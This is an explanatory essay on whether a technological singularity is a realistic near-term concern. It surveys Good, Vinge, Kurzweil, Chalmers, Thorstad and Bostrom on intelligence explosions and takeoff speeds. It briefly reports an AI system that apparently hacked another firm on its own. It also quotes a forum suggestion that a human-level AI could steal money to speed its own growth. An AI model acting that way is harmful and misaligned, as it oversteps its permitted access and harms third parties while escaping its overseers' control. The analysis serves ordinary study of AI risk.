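# Is a technological singularity a realistic near-term concern, and what would it mean for human dignity?

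## What the singularity is and what "near-term" means

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that people can no longer predict human affairs or carry them on as before. Most people who expect a singularity think it will come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI sharply accelerates AI progress and far surpasses human intelligence. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and for a long time mainly mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed it.

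*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names four start-ups working on self-improving AI, one of which, Recursive, advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence" on its website. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he spoke days after his company's technology had hacked another firm on its own. In October Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made a similar claim in *Import AI 477*, calling it "evident" that the early stages had begun. Whether they are right depends first on what "singularity" means, and the word has been used in several ways.

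### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity stop giving sensible answers. The first known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue. He was paraphrasing the conversation, so the word may be his own. The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, and it directly follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

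The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The definition nearly guarantees the early steps but not the explosion, because each new machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount. Good was hopeful about ultraintelligent machines, and opened the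 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with Ulam's word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as an event caused by technology creating beings with greater than human intelligence. He thought this could happen through computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He chose the word "singularity" because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared the change to evolution, in which animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans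 have left the animals.

Vinge called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity"; without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed. He also described how the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off, and no machine would ever wake up, though some would be very powerful.

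The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wide readership. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. He argued that technology speeds up exponentially, as evolution did before it, because each stage supplies the tools for the next. His illustration is a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

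Kurzweil added that the growth rates would "still be finite". He thought they would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves, because he expected humans to merge with their machines. Good, by contrast, had pictured machines leaving people behind. Kurzweil returned to the theme in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates for their predictions.

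### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, sorted them into three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group he founded. The first, accelerating change, is Kurzweil's idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, this school holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. The second is Vinge's idea that prediction has a limit, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky called this the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no signal escapes. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argued, by analogy with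 nuclear fission, that for this to happen each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. At 1.1, the total keeps growing until some physical limit stops it.

Chess shows that each of these can hold without the others. Suppose that human engineers improve chess programs a little faster every year, along a curve so regular that anyone can predict when a program will beat the world champion. Change accelerates, but no program improves itself and nobody is surprised. Suppose instead that engineers build one program that outplays everyone and never gets any better. Progress has stopped, but spectators can't predict the program's next move. Finally, suppose that after decades of stagnation a program rewrites its own code, goes from beginner to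 perfect play in a week, and prints a table with the best move for every position. This is an explosion, but anyone can predict the program's play by looking it up in the table.

Yudkowsky argued that the moderate versions of the three ideas support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's chip trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes both that such minds are predictable and that they would not speed anything up. The strong claim about prediction looks overstated in any case, because a spectator who cannot guess a champion program's next move can still be fairly sure that it will win.

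Much of the 2026 dispute comes from the same mixture. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) presents two South Africans who agree that the test is whether AI has begun to improve itself. Steven Boykey Sidley, an investor, expects Anthropic's model Claude to design and write the next Claude with human oversight "only at the edges", and concludes that the singularity has started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, uses the same test but disagrees that it has started. The article also quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who objected to Altman that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity", which amounts to saying that accelerating change does not prove an explosion. Altman had been more guarded in a 2025 essay. Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026) reports that he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished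 it from an AI system that updates its own code with full autonomy.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work on superintelligence shaped much of this debate, suggests why the dispute may be hard to settle. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), he compares the singularity to a fall into a black hole, in which the person who crosses the horizon notices nothing. If he is right, ordinary life is no evidence of whether we have reached the singularity. The intelligence explosion is the most useful of the three ideas for gathering evidence because researchers can measure parts of it.

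### The loop and its vocabulary

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do that work better. Such a loop does not necessarily lead to explosive progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare the AI loop to chip design, where better chips power better design tools. They think AI could differ in how much of the work the machines would do. As AI systems replace humans in more research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper has more than twenty authors, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic.

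That definition is stricter than some others. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the term by a loop that results in exponential growth in AI capabilities. But a quantity can grow exponentially for decades at a steady rate, so exponential growth alone would not meet the stricter definition, which requires the growth rate itself to rise.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on two opposing forces. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, while better AI supplies more research labour to find them. Economists and AI researchers express this balance as the returns to research effort, r. Chan and colleagues explain that once AI does all the research, progress fades over time if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

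Speed also depends on which parts of the industry the loop has to pass through. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or faster chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two broader kinds, one that also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology and one that needs both those advances and AI-driven chip production. The software route matters most for a near-term singularity because new chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can put improved software to work almost at once. Even the software route is limited by the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

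The process is supposed to end in superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it slow, moderate or fast depending on how long it takes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the human-level AI from which takeoff would start, so claiming to have built AGI is not the same as claiming that a singularity has happened.

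Superintelligence could also mean more than speed. Vinge called a human-like mind on faster hardware "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed was the important difference. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never have a single human insight.

### Four questions, and a meaning for "near-term"

"Is the singularity a realistic concern?" runs together at least four questions:

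1. Is a singularity possible at all?
2. Is it likely to happen at some time?
3. Is it likely within about ten years?
4. Is it likely enough, given what is at stake, to prepare for now?

People who seem to disagree about the singularity are often answering different questions. Roger Penrose and John Searle, whom Vinge cites, argued against the possibility of thinking machines. Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it almost certainly will, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, and a country that bans it leaves that advantage to others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was talking about timing when he replied to Altman's claim with "No, and nor does Altman". TechCentral reports that he pointed out that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*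 describes researchers as divided over the possibility, the timelines and the risks, and someone can agree with the sceptics on one of these questions and disagree with them on another.

Whether to prepare is a separate question because it depends on costs and stakes as well as probability. Someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2036 at 5 percent can call it unlikely and still want governments to prepare, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Similarly, Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but call for urgent preparation.

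If "near-term" means within about ten years, it covers the period up to the mid-2030s, which is soon enough that today's institutions would have to cope. We also need to specify which event is near-term, since the automation of AI research, an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and a transformed society could arrive at quite different times. Chan and colleagues think full automation of AI research within a few years is a possibility to take seriously, but they accept that superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. Someone could therefore consistently expect automated AI research by 2030 and no singularity before 2050.

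### Two senses of dignity

Dignity as moral status is a being's inalienable claim to a basic level of respect. A newborn, a prisoner and a patient in a coma all have it equally, and nobody can earn more of it or forfeit it. Dignity as a quality is worthiness, nobility or excellence, which a being can have more or less of. A person may show a great deal of it in bearing an illness and very little in a petty quarrel. A technology could damage one kind of dignity and leave the other intact. The dispute concerns posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits. Bioconservatism is the view that technology should not remake human nature, often because that would undermine dignity. Vinge credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule" for respect between very unequal minds, that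 one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself, but he could not find where Good had written it.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Philosophical argument can show, at best, that an explosion would follow from certain premises, and so which premise a sceptic has to reject, but it cannot supply a date. Mathematical models make the conditions exact. The simplest model of the feedback loop is dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the capability of AI, k is a constant, and p is the feedback exponent. If p equals 1, growth is exponential and stays finite at every date, as it does in Kurzweil's account. If p is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. (The exponent p has the same threshold of 1 as r but is a different number.) Such a model is only as good as the values put into it, and nobody has yet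 measured some of them, such as the drag from tasks that resist automation.

Tests of AI systems provide more recent evidence. Many report a time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. These tests can establish what a system does on tasks with a clear score, but success on them does not always carry over into productive work. Records from AI companies are the most direct evidence of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because the companies use their newest systems internally before anyone outside sees them. This also makes the records hard for outsiders to check, and even when AI writes a large share of the code, research may be only modestly faster.

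Forecasts and surveys can give a fair picture of informed opinion, and older forecasts can be checked against what happened. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and none did. The evidence on dignity consists of arguments and of documents that set out what people value. It can clarify what a singularity would put at risk, but not whether one is coming.

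## The philosophical argument from Good to Chalmers, and Thorstad's objections

Good's argument takes up only a few sentences, and for decades few academic philosophers examined it. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a specific premise. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes what would happen next.

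### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
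4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop creating them.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Penrose would object that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers answers that engineers could build a machine that uses those processes, since nothing in the argument requires AI to be a computer. Searle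 would object that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence through behaviour, because a system that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers moved the argument from evolution to a secondary role. One reason was that intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck. In that case, we can infer little from its evolution here about how hard it is to produce, because only beings who had that luck are around to consider the question.

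The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, and neither is brain simulation by itself, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. If brain simulation comes first, the argument needs a second method, and Chalmers expects simulated brains to help researchers find one. A single modest gain is enough to make the premise true. To reject it, someone would have to hold that humans are at a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to build minds stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and either would be an odd coincidence.

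### "Before long" means centuries

Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means "within centuries" and that "soon after" means "within decades". "Before too long" covers all three steps, and he treats it as centuries too, perhaps with an extra one allowed. He chose these figures to be cautious, and thought "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after". He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before 2040, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. That reason predates today's language models, so it counts for little now, but the argument never depended on it.

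On these definitions, the argument could be correct without supporting a near-term singularity. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and each of the two later steps takes thirty years, superintelligence arrives in 2090, which is consistent with the argument. Anyone who expects superintelligence by the mid-2030s must also claim that the first step is nearly complete and that the others will take a few years at most.

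Chalmers argues that the later steps would probably be quick because the machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computers. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics forbid this and that a real process would stop at some limit, but he thinks the limit is probably far above the speed of human thought.

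### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers supports it with a chain of machines. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ (delta) is the gap in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can build a machine more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and each new machine can do the same, the chain eventually reaches superintelligence.

The process of machines designing better machines continues only if more intelligent machines are also correspondingly better designers. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He admits that it may not hold for every possible system or indefinitely, but his argument only needs it to hold for one type of system over a limited number of steps, say a hundred, provided those steps add up to superintelligence.

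Two series that both start at a capability of 1, with a first gain of 10 percent, show how much depends on this. In the first, every machine is 10 percent more capable than its designer. In the second, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on.

| Design steps | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the previous one |
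|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 |

The constant series passes 1,000 at the seventy-third step, while the halving series never reaches 1.22. An observer who saw only the first step could not tell the two apart. The constant series is also less alarming when measured in years rather than steps. If each generation takes three months, as training a leading model can, 73 steps take about 18 years. Ten years is enough for 40 steps, which give a 45-fold gain. A faster explosion would require larger gains per step or shorter generations.

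The AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote one of the 26 commentaries, objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the chain must beat the last by at least δ. This answers the objection logically, but McDermott doubted that the next machine in such a chain can always be built. Chalmers acknowledged that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it.

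In the same reply, Chalmers passed on a parody he had heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teaching can achieve. Chalmers suggests that machine design may differ from teaching in these respects. He may be right, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't show that an explosion would happen.

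### The obstacles Chalmers allows

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. The structural obstacles to designing ever more intelligent machines are that human intelligence could be close to the maximum, that humans could be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, and that returns could diminish. He takes diminishing returns most seriously, but argues that speed would make up for some of the loss. A machine that thought no more deeply than a human genius, but did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, would be close to superintelligence.

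Chalmers uses the term "manifestation obstacle" for anything that keeps systems from using their ability to build better successors. War or an energy shortage could do this, but he thinks it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government probably wouldn't block AI, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

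The correlation obstacles come from the more basic objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. A person can be very good at algebra and bad at judging character, and some researchers regard the general factor that IQ tests measure as a statistical artefact. If intelligence is a collection of loosely related skills, "ten times more intelligent than a human" may have no clear meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that any measure humans devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

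He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". He supposes an ability, G, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming and AI research are plausible candidates. If people can build a machine that exceeds them in G, then G will explode, absent defeaters. Any other ability, H, will explode too if large enough increases in G always bring increases in H. So a machine could start an explosion by being good at AI research alone, even if it had no social judgement and wrote poetry badly.

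This is a good answer, but it narrows the conclusion. A runaway increase in the ability to do AI research would matter to most people only through its effects on medicine, weapons, politics or the economy, and each of those effects depends on a further correlation. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that the link can be indirect, because a machine that lacks some ability might still design another machine that has it. AI research also requires several skills, including choosing problems, running experiments and interpreting results, and if one of them lags behind, it holds back the others.

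### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines can approach the human level of it. He attacks the further hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans orders of magnitude behind. To show how strong this claim is, he calculates that intelligence growing 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would take twenty years.

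#### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so predicting one is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He gives world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that people should give the singularity hypothesis low credence, though he doesn't specify a number, until its defenders offer much better evidence. He was harsher in his 2022 working paper of the same title, where he asked for "very low credence" and called the growth assumptions "implausible", which became "undersupported" in the published version.

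Anyone who predicts a thousandfold gain does bear the burden of proof, but a more modest prediction needs less support. World population stayed finite, yet on the UN's projection it will have grown almost sevenfold in two centuries. A burst of AI progress that levelled off in the same way could still be very disruptive.

#### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, like fish in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. In computer chips, the closest case to AI, Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 because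 companies put more money and people into research, even as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He allows that AI would be better at one part of research, keeping up with a growing body of knowledge.

The evidence that research productivity falls is strong, but it doesn't settle whether progress slows. Transistor counts kept doubling through that eighteen-fold decline because research effort rose enough to offset it. In the AI loop, better AI would supply the extra effort, so the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort.

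The rate at which returns diminish also matters greatly. Thorstad correctly writes that even a small decline becomes very large over many cycles, but the process might reach superintelligence first. In the halving series above, capability levels off at 1.21. If each gain is instead 90 percent of the previous one, returns still diminish, but capability levels off at about 2.7. Even at 99 percent, returns diminish, but capability passes 1,000 after 125 steps and levels off at about 17,000.

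#### Bottlenecks

Thorstad argues that the slowest parts of self-improvement limit its overall speed, a point he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Mathematicians have worked on search algorithms for a long time, so there may be little left to gain there. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of those thousands of times more efficient overnight.

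Of the five objections, this one sets the clearest limit on speed, but the limit can still be high. If nine-tenths of AI research could be sped up in this way, research would go ten times faster and two years of progress would take about ten weeks. That would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, though the speedup would be far from infinite. The size of the fraction that can't be sped up therefore matters more than whether there is one, and it may shrink as AI learns to do more of the work.

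#### Resource limits

Growth in nature stops when it runs out of resources or reaches a physical limit. Thorstad again draws his evidence from chips. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and risks overheating the circuit. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and quantum effects begin to interfere at that scale. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the rest think it already has.

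Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he and Thorstad disagree about where the limits are. A limit on transistor size is weak evidence of where the limit on intelligence lies. A software-driven explosion would not need smaller transistors, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a chip shortage could slow it indirectly.

#### Capability lags behind its inputs

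Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972. Anyone who believes that should explain what sense of "intelligence" makes it true. If intelligence instead grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

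The evidence shows that raw computing power is a poor stand-in for intelligence, but it is less convincing about intelligence itself, because the result depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess players are ranked by Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits the computer scientist Toby Walsh with the general point that growth that looks exponential on one measure can look linear on another. Walsh used this point to argue against the singularity. Chalmers had similarly conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

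Thorstad invites defenders to produce a metric that does rise exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete, which may double many times. But a system that handles tasks twice as long is not clearly twice as intelligent, or twice as good at research. The most useful measure for the feedback loop may be how much a better system speeds up AI research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts capture.

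### Turing and the average human

These objections all bear on the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad complains that Chalmers offers very little support for it. Chalmers's main evidence is that a fairly small difference in design ability leads to a large difference in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing important.

Thorstad replies, first, that the Turing example is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He readily believes that returns were high then, but Chalmers needs them to stay high through many rounds of self-improvement, and one early observation can't show that they will. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed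 a computer, so the two don't rise together even among humans. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. It also isn't obvious that the gap between Turing and an average human was small.

Both replies succeed in removing the support for the thesis. They don't show that it is false, and Thorstad doesn't claim they do. He says his case leaves the singularity physically possible. He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's argument, which divides design effort by the difficulty of making progress.

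### Replies to Thorstad, and what remains open

In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson disagree with recent critics, including Thorstad. They distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and their own mathematical model. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios "highly improbable", but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

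When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter questioned its assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. The commenter argued that copies of one system share the same training and ideas, so running two isn't like hiring two people. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of copying a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first and can retrain and develop new ideas. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but objected that a whole company of Avas would share her blind spots and that science often advances through fierce disagreement. Both positions are reasonable, and only an experiment with large groups of AI researchers could show how soon extra copies stop helping.

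Chalmers's first two premises largely survive Thorstad's objections. Thorstad grants something close to the first for the sake of argument, and his objections do little to weaken the second, which requires only one modest gain beyond the human level. Neither premise includes a date. The third premise is much weaker. As a claim about every increase in intelligence, it is almost certainly false, since Chalmers himself doubts that it holds without limit, and in its restricted form it lacks a good argument. But Thorstad's evidence comes mostly from drugs, crops, chips and games, so it can't show how quickly returns diminish when AI works on AI. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, and how much of the work still has to wait for people, experiments or chips.

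## Bostrom's assessment of the intelligence explosion and his critics

Nick Bostrom's account of the intelligence explosion depends on how much work goes into improving AI and how hard further improvement is. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, avoids the word "singularity" because writers have used it in so many senses and because of its "techno-utopian connotations". He argues from how machines would improve and puts little weight on economic history, though he does report a pattern of accelerating growth. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the age of hunting and gathering, 909 years under farming and 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

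### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power (O) is the design effort spent on improving the system, weighted by quality, so a skilled engineer counts for more than a poor one. Recalcitrance (R) is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. Doubling O speeds up the system's improvement as much as halving R does.

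At first, people supply nearly all the optimisation power. As the system becomes more capable, it does more of the work itself, until it passes what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Suppose human effort is worth 100 units. When the system adds 5, doubling its contribution raises the total by only about 5 percent. The same doubling raises the total by 50 percent at the crossover, where the system contributes 100 units, and by about 91 percent once it contributes 1,000. The feedback loop can therefore be barely noticeable before the crossover and still dominate soon after it.

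*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes Bostrom's three kinds of takeoff: a slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Governments would have time to pass laws and build new institutions during a slow takeoff, but hardly anyone would have time to notice a fast one. Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff much more likely than a slow one.

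Whether he is right depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, does all its own design work, and has optimisation power proportional to its intelligence. Suppose also that its intelligence initially rises by 0.5 a year.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth equation | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
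| rises as fast as optimisation power | dI/dt = 0.5 | 2 years | 18 years | 1,998 years |
| stays the same | dI/dt = 0.5 × I | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = 0.5 × I² | 1 year | 1.8 years | just under 2 years |

If recalcitrance keeps pace with optimisation power, a designer a thousand times better faces a problem a thousand times harder, and progress never speeds up. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it falls in proportion to 1/I, intelligence becomes infinite after two years, which is impossible but shows how sharply growth would accelerate. In general, if optimisation power grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, the feedback exponent p is a − b, which equals 0, 1 and 2 in these three cases.

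None of the three cases is a fast takeoff, even where the exponent makes growth accelerate, because the initial rate determines how long the takeoff lasts. To finish in three days, even the most explosive case in the table would need to start about 240 times faster, doubling the system's intelligence in the first day and a half. Bostrom's formula is compatible with all his types of takeoff, so his forecast needs separate evidence about recalcitrance.

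### Would improvement stay easy?

To illustrate an explosion, Bostrom supposes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months while human effort stays roughly constant, which he says would be roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. Bostrom then adds the system's own effort, which equals the human effort at the crossover and grows with the system's intelligence. From there, the system's capability doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

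He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level:

- A new system could quickly absorb a huge store of human writing, such as the Library of Congress.
- Its owners could run it on faster hardware, or on more of it.
- Researchers might have everything in place except one insight, so that finding it produces a sudden leap.
- A system's general reasoning might improve unnoticed while its specialised skills were still better, and then take over as the main source of progress.
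- If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, its makers could soon simplify it and run it faster.

Thorstad finds that none of these supports a long explosion. Larger datasets, better hardware and simplified brain simulations are plausible improvements, but each gives a limited boost. Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain simulations may soon bring diminishing returns. Thorstad regards the sudden insight and the switch to general reasoning as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen, because Bostrom offers no evidence that either is likely.

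Some members of the reading group had made a similar objection. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one asked why a human-level system that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching that level. The same reasoning applies to hardware, because developers who can improve a system by buying more chips will probably do so early. The commenter turned out to be largely right about reading, because companies trained language models on much of the public internet while those models were still far below human level at most tasks. This source of sudden progress is therefore largely gone. Another participant suggested that a human-level system might have resources that weaker ones lack, because it could earn or steal money. This is a better argument for a jump, but it holds only if the system is both capable and free to act.

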